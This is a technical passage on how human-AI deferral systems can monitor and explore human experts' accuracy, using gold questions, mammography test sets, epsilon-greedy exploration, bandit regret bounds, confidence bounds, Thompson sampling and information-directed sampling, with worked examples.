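Companies that pay people to label data often mix in *gold questions*, items with known answers, and may exclude workers who get too many wrong. Easy gold questions are effective at detecting people who click at random throughout, but less effective at detecting people whose accuracy has only partly declined. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, half of the workers whose accuracy dropped sharply still passed checks that used obvious pictures.

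That can happen for two reasons. Someone who has become worse at telling similar animals apart may still recognise every obvious picture, and ten checks in a session are too few to catch occasional inattention reliably. A worker who clicks at random on one picture in five, with ten categories to choose from, would still get 82% of obvious pictures right and would pass all ten checks about one time in seven.

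Harder gold questions are better at detecting a loss of skill. A deferral system could take them from past cases that were near the boundary and now have known answers. It would have to replace them regularly, because workers may remember the questions or share the answers. Many hard cases lack a trustworthy answer, and leaving those out makes the test easier than the actual work.

### Test sets for mammography readers

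Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK has to take part in PERFORMS, a testing scheme that releases new sets of cases twice a year. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes each set as 60 challenging cases with many more cancers than usual. Across ten sets, 27% of the breasts had cancer. The average reader found 87.5% of those and correctly cleared 79.2% of the others. A commercial AI system that read the same cases found 88.7% and cleared 87.4%.

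Such a test compares people and a model on identical cases with known answers, as a deferral rule would require. But readers know they are taking a test with many cancers in it, and they flagged about a fifth of the healthy breasts. In ordinary English screening, first readers recalled about 5% of women. Some of this gap is due to the test's harder cases, but if readers are also quicker to flag a case when cancers are common, the test understates their specificity in practice. A system that set its deferral boundary from these scores might send readers too few cases.

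The tests may still rank readers correctly. Miglioretti and colleagues checked this by giving 83 US radiologists test sets of about 110 mammograms and comparing the results with their clinical work. Across all sets, the correlation between test sensitivity and clinical sensitivity was 0.15. It was 0.46 for sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, and close to zero for sets with 30. By the squared-correlation formula, a correlation of 0.46 removes 21% of the variance and one of 0.15 removes 2%. Miglioretti and colleagues think obvious cancers do little to distinguish readers because nearly everyone finds them, but they have no clear explanation for why fewer cancers should help.

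Earlier studies gave similar or weaker results. Among 39 British readers, several PERFORMS measures had correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 with clinical performance. A study of 20 radiologists found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57. Another study, of 27 radiologists, found a correlation of 0.41 for specificity but no evidence of one for sensitivity.

Correlations can be low even if the tests are good, because the clinical figures are noisy too. The radiologists in the study by Miglioretti and colleagues read an average of only 26 mammograms with cancer in three years, so a clinical sensitivity of 87% has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. If the test score and the clinical score each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

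The tests may also predict which readers will improve. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found a correlation of 0.69 between their sensitivity on a test set and the change in their cancer detection rate around the year they first took part. Readers with lower specificity on the test also tended to improve more (correlation −0.53), so some of the gain may have come from recalling more women.

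Taking a test may change how people read later. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to teach readers which features do not need a recall. According to an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023), 317 readers took the ordinary tests before and after this set, and their recall rate was significantly lower afterwards. That is useful for reducing false alarms, but it makes a reader's earlier scores an unfair baseline for detecting drift.

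A PERFORMS set is also too small to measure one reader's accuracy precisely. It contains about 32 breasts with cancer, which gives a single reader's sensitivity a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Two sets a year can identify a reader who is far below the others, but they cannot track changes within a working day, and a loss of skill after one set may go unnoticed until the next.

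## Epsilon-greedy exploration

Epsilon-greedy exploration measures people on real cases and uses their answers, whereas known-answer cases take up people's time without settling any real case. For each case, with probability 1 − ε, the system chooses the option that currently looks best. Otherwise (with probability ε), it picks uniformly at random from all K options. The option that looks best is therefore chosen with probability 1 − ε + ε/K, and each of the others with probability ε/K.

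With one model and one reader, setting ε to 4% sends the reader 2% of the cases that the model would otherwise keep, because half of the random picks go to the model. This is the same as the audit lottery at a rate of 2%, with binding audits.

### A deferral algorithm that learns as it goes

Dang and colleagues use this rule in a system that simultaneously learns to classify cases and to defer them. Its options are the possible class labels and whichever experts are available. Each round has five steps.

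1. The system computes a score for every label and every available expert. Each score is a weighted sum of the case's features plus a constant.
2. It subtracts the average score from all of them, so that they sum to zero whichever experts are present. Their order stays the same.
3. It gives the top-scoring option a probability of 1 − γₜ + γₜ/K and each of the others γₜ/K, then draws one. Here γₜ is the exploration rate in round t, an ε that can change over time.
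4. It finds out only whether the chosen label or expert was right.
5. It adjusts the weights, multiplying the size of the adjustment by one over the probability of the option it drew. This is the same inverse-probability weighting that keeps audit estimates unbiased.

With four labels, three experts and an exploration rate of 7%, the system has a 94% chance of choosing the favourite and a 1% chance of choosing each of the other six options. A correct answer from one of those six counts 94 times as much as a correct answer from the favourite, to make up for how rarely the system tries them.

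With this adjustment, a correct answer raises the chosen option's score relative to the others on similar cases. A wrong label changes nothing, and neither does a wrong expert answer in the experiments, where it carries the maximum cost. So if the favourite expert gets worse, that expert's mistakes do not lower the score. The score falls only when the system draws another option and that option is right. In the earlier scan example, a running average corrected an overestimate without exploration, but this algorithm needs exploration to correct both overestimates and underestimates.

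### Where the two-thirds power comes from

Regret here is how much the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed deferral rule chosen in hindsight. Dang and colleagues prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than in proportion to T^(2/3) if the exploration rate in round t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. That rate is 10% in round 1,000 and 2.2% in round 100,000.

The power of two thirds comes from balancing two costs. Suppose the rate stays at γ throughout. Exploration costs at most γT, since a random pick can lose at most one wrong answer. But a low rate makes learning noisy, because the rare picks get weights of up to K/γ. The variance of each adjustment is then proportional to 1/γ, and the noise adds a loss proportional to √(T/γ). The total is

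γT + C√(T/γ),

where C depends mainly on the number of options and the permitted size of the weights. It is smallest when γ is proportional to T^(−1/3), and both terms are then proportional to T^(2/3). The average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds. With regret proportional to √T, it would take 100 times as many.

The guarantee assumes that one set of weights suits every round. It still allows for some drift, because the case's features can include the time or the state of the system. A fixed rule could rely less on an expert towards the end of every shift, but it could not adjust for a decline in accuracy that the features don't reflect.

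The algorithm reaches the faster √T rate under what Dang and colleagues call a concentrated-score condition. Each label's score is its probability of being right, and each expert's score is one minus the expected cost of asking that expert. The condition requires the largest score in every round to be at least 1 − 1/√T of the total, which is 99.7% for 100,000 rounds.

No expert can have a share that large, because the label probabilities add up to one and an expert's score is at most one, which limits the expert's share to a half. The condition therefore requires one label to be almost certain and every expert to be almost always wrong or extremely expensive, in which case there is no reason to defer. The exploration schedule for this result is also impractical because, with seven options, the rate would stay at one half for at least the first 67,000 rounds. Dang and colleagues do not claim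 that their experiments meet the condition.

### Where the exploration goes

In their main experiment, Dang and colleagues set the exploration rate in round t to the smaller of 1/2 and 10/√t. This gives about 6,100 exploratory picks over 100,000 rounds and a final rate of 3.2%. The theoretical schedule of t^(−1/3) would give about 3,200 exploratory picks.

Less than half of this exploration measures the experts. With four labels and three available experts, 3/7 of the random picks go to an expert, or about 2,600 in the whole run and 875 for each expert. The other 3,500 select a class label. Because three of the four labels are wrong for any case, these picks produce about 2,600 wrong answers, or 2.6% of the stream. The experts' share is smaller when some are absent. Each expert starts the experiment with a 70% chance of being available, and at that level only about a third of random picks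 go to an expert.

The algorithm tries out labels because it has to learn classification from the same limited feedback. An organisation that already has a trained model can treat the model's answer as a single option. With one model and three experts, three-quarters of the random picks would then go to an expert, and the system would never give a real case a random label.

### An experiment with drifting experts

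The main experiment uses 100,000 news articles from a Reuters collection, each belonging to one of four categories. At the start, each of the three simulated experts is always right on two categories and guesses at random on the other two. The categories they know change gradually over the run. The first expert, for example, starts out knowing categories 1 and 2 and ends up knowing 3 and 4. The experts' availability also changes at random.

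Dang and colleagues report the results as curves averaged over five runs. Accuracy rose while the experts were changing, and the loss, which includes a small penalty for each consultation, stayed stable. The experts were usually right on the articles that the system sent them, so the system followed their changing knowledge to some extent. But the experiment used only one exploration schedule, so it cannot show how much exploration contributed or whether a lower rate would have done as well. An expert's accuracy on each forgotten category also fell from 100% to 25%, a far larger drift than anything in the evidence on radiologists. A decline of a few percentage points would take many more answers to detect.

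Dang and colleagues also ran an experiment with real human answers, from the CIFAR-10H photographs, but no drift. They divided the answers into three groups and added errors, so that each group was right only 43–45% of the time. They compared their algorithm with a simple rule that defers to a random expert when the classifier's confidence is below one half. The algorithm was right on 65.2% of images and the simple rule on 61.5%, but the algorithm consulted an expert on 95% of images and the simple rule on only 55%. If the penalty for a consultation were more than about a tenth of the penalty for a wrong answer, instead of the twentieth that the experiment assumed, the simple rule would score better on these same decisions. The algorithm might, however, have learned to defer less if the penalty had been higher.

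### Late changes and exploration floors

A falling exploration rate makes sense when the goal is to match the best fixed rule, because each new answer adds less to an estimate of something that does not change. But it makes the system slow to react if people's accuracy changes late in the run.

The table shows how long the Reuters schedule would take to collect 50 exploratory answers from one expert after a sudden change. The figures are for seven options and an expert who is always available but never the favourite. In the last column, the exploration rate cannot fall below 5%.

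| Round in which the expert changes | Exploration rate | Rounds needed | Rounds needed with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6% | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 11,400 | 7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 35,300 | 7,000 |

The exploration floor reduces the number of correct answers for as long as the system runs. If a random pick loses an average of 0.2 correct answers, exploring 5% of the time loses one correct answer in every 100 cases. *Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2025) notes that more exploration reveals a change sooner but also adds regret.

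Bandit theory links the best rate to the number of changes. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, study options whose success rates stay constant between sudden jumps. With A options and M jumps in T rounds, their forced-exploration rate is proportional to

√(A × M × ln T / T).

With one model, one reader, 100,000 cases and five jumps, the exploration rate comes to 3.4% if the constant of proportionality is 1. Half of the exploration cases go to the reader, or one in 59 of all cases. Four times as many jumps would double the rate. The formula has a square root because the loss from exploring is proportional to the rate, while the delay after each jump is inversely proportional to it.

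If jumps occur at a steady pace, M/T stays constant and so does the required rate, apart from the slowly growing logarithm, which is the argument for a floor. But the formula comes from a regret bound for large, well-separated jumps, so it does not directly give a floor for someone who slowly loses a skill.

Too little exploration can greatly increase regret even if changes are rare. Besson and colleagues cite a result by Garivier and Moulines that if an algorithm has regret R on a problem without changes, there is a similar problem with at most two changes on which its regret is at least proportional to T/R. Leaving out the constant, an algorithm with a regret of only 12 over 100,000 unchanging rounds could have a regret of more than 8,000 after a change. For an algorithm with a regret of 316, the figure after a change is also about 316. The first algorithm does well on the stable problem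 because it rarely tries the worse option, so it takes very long to detect that this option has become the better one.

Nobody knows the number of changes in advance. Besson and colleagues raise the exploration rate each time their system detects one. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) instead lets the rate fall after each detected change and resets it to a high level after the next. In most of the paper's simulations, this matched or improved on a constant rate. When the simulated environment changed about every 200 rounds, constant exploration often failed to detect the changes in time, and the falling rate had lower regret. However, a change that goes undetected does not reset the falling rate.

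### Apple tasting and the price of information

Whether exploration requires a large sacrifice depends on whether the option that provides information could also be the best choice. In the *apple tasting* problem, someone sorting apples can either taste an apple, which reveals whether it is good but uses it up, or pass it on and learn nothing about it.

Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, describe a modern version in which a system can serve a cheap model's answer or pay for a stronger model's answer, which they assume is always right. As with the infallible experts that Saketos and colleagues assume, the system learns whether the cheap answer was correct only if it pays. Paying is sometimes the best decision even apart from this information, because the loss from a wrong answer is larger than the fee.

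Their other example is a spam filter that can put an email in the inbox, put it in the spam folder, or ask the recipient. Asking incurs a loss of c, and a wrong placement incurs a loss of 1. Asking is the best choice for sufficiently doubtful emails if c is below a half, but it is never the best choice if c is above a half, because even a blind guess between the two folders loses only a half on average. In that case, the only benefit of asking is information, and the filter has to accept a higher average loss to get it.

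This difference changes how fast regret grows. If two options differ in accuracy by d, it takes on the order of 1/d² answers to tell which is better.

- If gathering an answer means using the option that is worse by d, each answer costs d. The total is about 1/d. Ignoring the difference altogether would cost dT, so the loss is at its worst when d is around 1/√T, and is then about √T.
- If each answer costs a fixed fee f, the total is about f/d². The loss is at its worst when d is around (f/T)^(1/3), and is then about f^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

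For T = 100,000 cases and a fee equal to one wrong answer, the two results are about 316 and 2,150, ignoring constants. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proves that T^(2/3) is unavoidable in the worst case for a broad class of two-outcome problems in which information requires an action that carries such a fee.

Both situations occur in deferral. A binding audit near the deferral boundary resembles apple tasting, because the reader's answer may be the better one and the harm from using it shrinks with the gap in accuracy. A parallel reading or a known-answer case takes the reader the same time however small the gap is, and it never improves the decision by itself. The results describe the worst case over long runs, so they do not justify preferring binding audits on cases the model handles confidently, where using the reader's answer is likely to do harm.

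The T^(2/3) bound of Dang and colleagues has a different origin. Their exploratory picks are real decisions, and with a fixed set of experts the problem includes ordinary bandit problems, for which no method can do better than a √T scale. Older methods achieve that scale when the list of candidate rules is limited, but they need a lot of computation when the list is long. The bound is weaker because the algorithm is built to run quickly, and nobody has shown that deferral itself requires the slower rate.

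In apple tasting, a system can also do better by varying how long it explores. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, analyse a rule that starts a probe with a small probability in each round. During a probe, the system uses the option that reveals both results, and it continues for as long as that option has done better since the probe began. In deferral, the reader would keep the cases until the model caught up, whereas an isolated audit returns the next case to the model even if the reader has just done better. Each completed probe loses at most one unit more than never probing, plus the penalty for switching there and back. If the starting probability is about 1/√T for a run of T rounds, or one round in 316 when T is 100,000, total regret stays proportional to √T.

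### What a uniform rate gets right and wrong

Epsilon-greedy works the same way whether a reader is tired, out of practice or new to the job, so it requires no theory of why people's accuracy changes. It also does not depend on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. An outside inspector can check it by comparing the share of random picks in the log with the stated rate. Because the probability of each pick is known, analysts can also compute weighted estimates of accuracy.

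Balagopalan and colleagues show that when information requires an action that is never the best choice, a form of epsilon-greedy achieves the best possible growth rate for regret, T^(2/3). For problems like apple tasting, they reach √T with a different rule, which explores an option less the worse it looks. In their test on 12,648 questions, however, a simple method that explores first and then commits to what it has learned was competitive despite its worse theoretical growth rate. They attribute this to the small number of questions relative to the 138 features describing each one.

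Epsilon-greedy's main weakness is that it treats all cases and all people alike. A £10 payment and a £100,000 payment have the same chance of going to the option that looks worse. A fraud analyst with 5,000 recent answers gets as many exploratory cases as a new colleague with 20, although the estimate of the colleague's accuracy is much less certain. Designers can set a lower exploration rate for high-stakes cases, as long as it stays above zero.

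A uniform rate also concentrates the extra errors where the information is least useful. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a week on which it is seven percentage points more accurate than the reader, and another 1,000 near the deferral boundary, where it is one point more accurate. Binding audits of 2% of each group cause 14 extra errors a week in the first group and 0.2 in the second.

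## Information-directed sampling and other exploration guided by uncertainty

Exploration can also depend on how uncertain the estimate of each analyst's accuracy is, so that a new analyst gets more exploratory cases than one with a long record. Confidence bounds, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling all work this way, but they can lead to different choices on the same case.

Suppose a reader is equally likely to be sharp or tired, and remains in the same state throughout. The reader's accuracy in each state is known, but the reader's current state is not.

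| | Model | Reader if sharp | Reader if tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard case | 85% | 90% | 75% |
| Easy case | 99.5% | 99% | 93% |

The system should give a reader hard cases only when the reader is sharp, not tired. After each answer, it receives feedback on whether the answer was right. For now, we ignore how much of the reader's time this takes.

A greedy system keeps a hard case because the reader's expected accuracy is 82.5% and the model's is 85%. It then gets no new data on the reader, so it keeps every later hard case too. If the reader is sharp, this adds five wrong answers per 100 hard cases for as long as the system runs.

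### Confidence bounds

An upper confidence bound is the highest accuracy that is still plausible given the evidence. A system that uses these bounds chooses the option whose bound is highest. In the example, the reader's bound on hard cases stays at 90%, and the system defers every hard case to the reader, until the evidence has practically ruled out that the reader is sharp. When a bound is too high, it leads the system to defer cases, and the reader's answers then lower the bound.

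Saketos and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which the experts are infallible and the language model's accuracy is unknown. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a lower confidence bound instead, because a low estimate of the model's accuracy leads to more reviews.

In their experiments, the language model answers each question 20 times and submits the most common answer. The share of the 20 answers that agree with it is the confidence level. For each level, the algorithm counts the reviewed answers, n, and the share that were right, ĥ. The lower bound is the smallest accuracy q for which

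n × [ĥ ln(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) ln((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where T is the total number of rounds. The expression in square brackets, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly an accuracy of q would explain the observed record. The algorithm defers a question if the lower bound for its confidence level is below a threshold, which falls as the experts' queue gets longer.

If a review costs a quarter as much as a wrong answer and the queue is always empty, the threshold is 75%. With 100,000 questions and 90% of the reviewed answers right, the lower bound is 56% after 50 reviews and 81% after 500. The system starts to accept the model's answers at that level only after about 190 reviews, when the lower bound passes 75%.

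If the accuracies of all K confidence levels differ from the thresholds by at least γ, regret grows at most in proportion to K ln T / γ. In the worst case it grows roughly as √(KT), and Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better.

They also tested a version that uses the observed average ĥ instead of the lower bound. Over 100,000 questions, its regret was 2.5 to 25 times that of KL-PBD in nine combinations of language model and question set. On medical exam questions with one of the models, its regret was equivalent to about 2,240 wrong answers, compared with 100 for KL-PBD. The cause was the trap described earlier, with the roles reversed. Results depended heavily on early luck. In 100 runs of one combination, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and runs that deferred less had higher regret.

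To track a person, a system would use the same formula to calculate an upper bound on their accuracy. In the earlier scan example, a reader who got 40 of 50 cases right would have an upper bound of 98% over a run of 100,000 cases. That is well above the model's 85%, so the system would keep deferring to the reader after one bad week and avoid the trap. However, it would be slower to reject readers who really are worse than the model. If a reader's true accuracy is 80%, the system takes about 1,540 cases to stop deferring, which adds about 77 wrong answers in total, compared with 50 every week in the trap.

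However, the formula assumes that accuracy never changes. Once the upper bound falls below 85%, the system stops deferring, so the bound stays where it is even if the reader's accuracy later recovers.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. To do this, the system draws one state of the world from its current beliefs and acts as if that state were true. In the example, it at first draws "sharp" half the time, so it defers half of the hard cases.

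Each answer then changes the odds that the reader is sharp. A right answer on a hard case multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Starting from even odds, one wrong answer lowers the chance that the reader is sharp to 29%, and the system defers 29% of hard cases. From the same starting point, four right answers in a row would raise the chance to 67.5%, just above the two-thirds needed for the reader's expected accuracy to match the model's.

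### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose weighing what each choice is expected to lose against what it is expected to reveal. The system sets the probability of each option so as to minimise the *information ratio*:

Ψ = (expected loss)² / (expected information gain).

The loss is relative to the best option. The information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about which option is best, measured by entropy. For two possibilities with probabilities x and 1 − x, entropy is

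H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

which is one bit when they are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain.

Keeping a hard case loses 5 percentage points of accuracy if the reader is sharp and nothing if the reader is tired. The expected loss is 0.025 wrong answers, and the system learns nothing. Deferring the case loses 10 points if the reader is tired and nothing if the reader is sharp, an expected loss of 0.05. It gains

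H(0.825) − ½H(0.90) − ½H(0.75) ≈ 0.029 bits,

or about 3% of what the system needs to know. If it defers with probability q, the ratio is

Ψ = (0.025 + 0.025q)² / 0.029q.

This is smallest at q = 1, so information-directed sampling defers every hard case at first.

If a is the expected loss from keeping a case and b is the expected loss from deferring it, the best probability of deferring, q, is a/(b − a), or 1 if b is at most twice a. Here b is exactly twice a, so the system only just defers every hard case. If a tired reader were right on 74% of hard cases instead of 75%, the system would defer 83% of them.

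The square in the ratio limits exploration. Without it, the best q would be 1 no matter how inaccurate a tired reader was. The amount of information doesn't affect q here, because only one of the two options provides any.

The table shows how often each method defers a hard case as the system's belief changes.

| Chance that the reader is sharp | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling |
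|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| 29% | 0% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Information-directed sampling explores less than Thompson sampling when the reader is probably tired, but it defers more cases than Thompson sampling when the chance of a sharp reader is above a third. When that chance is 70%, Thompson sampling still keeps 30% of hard cases, even though keeping a case has a higher expected loss than deferring it and gives the system no new information.

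### The regret bound

The information ratio limits the total loss. By definition, the expected loss on each case equals √(Ψ × information gained). Adding this up over T cases and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the total is at most the square root of the sum of the ratios times the sum of the information gains. The system cannot gain more information than it lacked at the start, so

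expected regret ≤ √(Ψ̄ × H × T),

where Ψ̄ is the average ratio and H is the initial entropy of the belief about which option is best.

Russo and Van Roy show that with K options, information-directed sampling keeps the ratio at or below K/2, provided that the loss on a single case is at most one unit and entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. With one model, one reader and 10,000 hard cases, regret is therefore at most 83 wrong answers. In the sharp-or-tired example, the ratio never exceeds 0.28, which lowers the limit to 44. The greedy system's regret averages 250.

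Thompson sampling has the same K/2 guarantee, but information-directed sampling did better in Russo and Van Roy's simulations of several standard bandit problems.

The *knowledge gradient*, an alternative, scores an answer by how much it is expected to improve the next decision. In the example, no single answer can change that decision, because a right answer raises the reader's expected accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.2%. The first answer therefore scores zero, and a system using the knowledge gradient never defers. Information-directed sampling avoids this because it also gives weight to evidence that is useful only when combined with later answers.

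Information-directed sampling assigns no value to evidence that could never affect a decision. If the reader were right on 84% of hard cases when alert and 80% when tired, the model would be more accurate either way, so the system would never send those cases to the reader. That is sensible for choosing who decides, but a manager would learn nothing about how accurate the reader is.

### Easy cases judged alone

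On an easy case, the reader is less accurate than the model in either state, so Thompson sampling never defers the case to the reader. A system using confidence bounds also leaves it to the model, because the reader's upper confidence bound is 99%, below the model's 99.5%. Information-directed sampling does the same when applied to that case alone, because the best option is already known. Epsilon-greedy still sends the reader a few of these cases.

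The refusal looks right for each easy case, but the reader's answer would also give information about the hard ones. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with an extreme example. One of K options gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, while a further option always gives less than 1 but reveals which of the K is best. Thompson sampling and confidence-bound methods never choose the revealing option, so they try the others one by one, and their regret grows in proportion to K. Information-directed sampling identifies the best option by choosing the revealing one once.

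That works when every round offers the same options. If the options vary from case to case, the system also has to consider how much an answer would help with other cases. In *Contextual Information-Directed Sampling*, Hao, Lattimore and Qin (2022) compare two ways of extending the method. *Conditional* information-directed sampling counts only information about the best choice for the current case. The *contextual* form sets the probabilities of choosing each option for all kinds of case together, and counts information about the best choice for each kind.

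In one example, half the rounds offer k options, only one of which is good. The other half offer a safe option and one that earns less reward but reveals everything about the k options. The conditional form never chooses the revealing option, and its regret grows in proportion to k. The contextual form does choose it, and its regret does not depend on k.

Taking all cases into account can also reduce exploration. In another example, one kind of case reveals the information at no loss, while another reveals it only at a large loss. The conditional form may incur the large loss, whereas the contextual form waits for a case that reveals the information at no loss.

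### What an easy audit is worth

In the sharp-or-tired example, giving an easy case to the reader in a binding audit costs 0.005 expected errors if the reader is sharp and 0.065 if the reader is tired, or 0.035 on average. The information gained about the reader's state is

H(0.96) − ½H(0.99) − ½H(0.93) ≈ 0.019 bits.

This is about two thirds of what a hard case provides. If h is the share of hard cases, the contextual ratio is

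Ψ = [h(0.025 + 0.025q₁) + (1 − h) × 0.035q₂]² / [h × 0.029q₁ + (1 − h) × 0.019q₂],

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of deferring a hard case and an easy case. It is smallest when the system defers every hard case and no easy ones, whatever the value of h.

This is because a binding audit of an easy case adds more than twice as many expected errors per bit of information as deferring a hard case. Deferring a hard case instead of keeping it adds 0.025 expected errors, or 0.87 per bit, while the audit adds 1.85 per bit. The audit yields 0.019 bits, so to be worthwhile it would have to add fewer than 0.87 × 0.019, or about 0.016, expected errors.

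A parallel reading could meet that limit, because it uses only the reader's time. A limit of 0.016 means that avoiding one wrong answer must be worth at least 61 readings. At 50 mammograms an hour, 61 readings take a radiologist about an hour and a quarter, which seems little time to spend to avoid a missed cancer. If ordinary deferrals also had a labour cost, the limit would be higher, because information from them would cost more.

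However, a parallel reading of a hard case is a better use of the same time, because it provides 0.029 bits instead of 0.019 and does not risk a wrong decision by a tired reader. Easy cases are more useful when hard ones are too scarce to keep the estimate current.

Easy audits also become more attractive as the system loses confidence in the reader. When the chance that the reader is sharp has fallen to 10%, deferring hard cases to learn about the reader is likely to cause errors. The limit for an easy audit rises to 0.051 expected errors, so a parallel reading is worthwhile if avoiding one wrong answer is worth 20 readings. A binding audit, at 0.059, is only slightly above the limit. A greedy system would be caught in the trap at this point.

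These results depend on the assumption that a reader who is sharp on easy cases is always sharp on hard ones. If the two states instead have a correlation of 0.3, an easy answer provides only 0.0015 bits about the hard cases. This is about a twelfth as much, close to the estimate from the squared-correlation formula. With the reader equally likely to be sharp or tired, an easy parallel reading would then be worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong answer were worth at least about 750 readings, or 15 hours of work.

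### When information goes out of date

The example so far assumes that the reader stays sharp or tired permanently. Suppose instead that the reader's state has a one-in-1,000 chance of changing after every case, and the system knows this. If poor answers have lowered the estimated probability that the reader is sharp to 5%, it rises to about 25% after 300 cases without any new answers. Thompson sampling then defers 25% of hard cases instead of 5%, and information-directed sampling defers 20% instead of 3%. Both methods therefore defer more hard cases to the reader without a separate exploration rate.

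A greedy system that has stopped asking the reader will not start again, even if it knows that people change. Without new answers, its estimate of the chance that the reader is sharp can rise to 50% but no further, and it asks the reader only when that chance is above two thirds. To start asking again, a system must also act on its uncertainty.

If people change too quickly, however, exploration is wasted. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. One is known to land heads 99% of the time. The other is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, but someone replaces it after almost every toss. Thompson sampling chooses the second coin about half the time, because that coin may currently be the better one. It earns at most 75 cents a toss, compared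 with 99 cents for always choosing the first coin.

Information-directed sampling has the same weakness if it counts only information about the best choice for the current case. For example, a reader might be sharp or tired at random on each case. The reader's answer on one case then gives no information about the next, but following the formula still means deferring every hard case, which adds 0.025 expected errors each time.

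*Predictive sampling*, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, gives less weight to information that will soon be useless. It has three steps.

1. The system draws a plausible sequence of future results for every option.
2. It estimates how good each option is now, as if it had already seen those future results.
3. It chooses the option with the highest estimate.

If a reader's accuracy hardly changes, future answers are strong evidence of the reader's current accuracy. The estimates then vary widely from one draw to the next, so the reader's estimate is sometimes higher than the model's, and the reader gets a case. If accuracy changes quickly, that evidence is weak, so the estimates stay close to the average and the system explores less. When nothing changes, the method is identical to Thompson sampling.

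Liu and colleagues derive an exact formula for options whose average results drift back towards a long-run level, with normally distributed noise. We can apply it roughly to a reader whose accuracy varies around 85% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The faster the reader's accuracy changes, the smaller the variance of the predictive sampling estimates compared with Thompson sampling. Suppose the system has no recent answers. If the correlation between the reader's accuracy now and later falls to about a third after 1,000 cases, the variance is 73% of the variance under Thompson sampling. If the correlation falls that far after 100 cases, the figure is 37%, and after 10 cases it is 7%.

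In simulations with two drifting options, predictive sampling collected more reward than Thompson sampling at every combination of drift speeds that Liu and colleagues tried. But the simulations gave the system each option's drift speed, which an organisation would have to estimate from past data.

Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, extend the regret bound to changing conditions. A system that tracks a moving target keeps losing something, so they limit the average loss per case:

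average loss ≤ √(Γ × entropy rate of the best choice).

Γ is the largest information ratio, and the entropy rate measures how much new uncertainty about the best choice arises with each case. Only changes in who is best count toward this rate. In one simulation, the results of two options constantly rose and fell together, but the better option changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. The speed of the shared swings hardly affected the algorithms' regret.

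For one model and one reader, Min and Russo's general bound for Thompson sampling is 3.2 wrong answers per 100 cases if the better decider changes once every 10,000 cases on average, and 8.9 if it changes once every 1,000. In the sharp-or-tired example, choosing the wrong decider every time would lose only 5 or 10 per 100 hard cases, so a bound of 8.9 guarantees very little. Min and Russo also prove that for some problems no method can do much better than their bound.

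When change is that fast, they recommend a less ambitious target, such as switching options only when the current one has become worse than the best by more than a set margin. For example, a deferral system could ignore gaps of less than five percentage points and explore only enough to find larger ones.

### Compared with epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy needs only a random number and the current estimates. Information-directed sampling also needs a probability for every state the readers might be in, and it must calculate the expected loss and information gain of each option. With two states, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Russo and Van Roy prove that the best solution never has to mix more than two options, but exact calculation can still become impractical with many readers, kinds of case and patterns of drift.

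*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an approximation to Thompson sampling in which the system trains several neural networks on slightly altered copies of the same data and uses one of them, picked at random, to choose its action. Disagreement among the networks serves as a measure of uncertainty. Hao and colleagues developed an approximate version of contextual information-directed sampling and tested it with a neural network.

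Errors in the assumed model are a more serious problem than computing time. Suppose a reader has lost skill only on hard cases, and now gets 75% of those right but still 99% of easy ones. The system in the example does not allow for this combination. On average, it treats an answer on an easy case as evidence that the reader is sharp, and an answer on a hard case as evidence, with about 2.2 times the weight, that the reader is tired. If it collects three easy answers for every hard one, the easy answers outweigh the hard ones, and the system becomes more certain that the reader is sharp as it collects more data. It then defers all the hard cases, which adds ten wrong answers per 100.

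An epsilon-greedy system that estimates accuracy separately for hard and easy cases would find the 75% directly, though it would need more answers. Theoretical guarantees for the more sophisticated methods usually assume that this kind of error does not occur. For example, *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) assumes that the formula for losses is known except for its parameters.

Information-directed sampling is also harder for an outsider to inspect than epsilon-greedy. An inspector would have to reconstruct the system's estimates and their uncertainty before each case, then recalculate the ratio. The system can log the probability of every choice, but these probabilities are often 0 or 1, so the log cannot be used to calculate a weighted estimate of the reader's accuracy on every kind of case. Confidence-bound methods have the same problem because their choices are normally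 deterministic.

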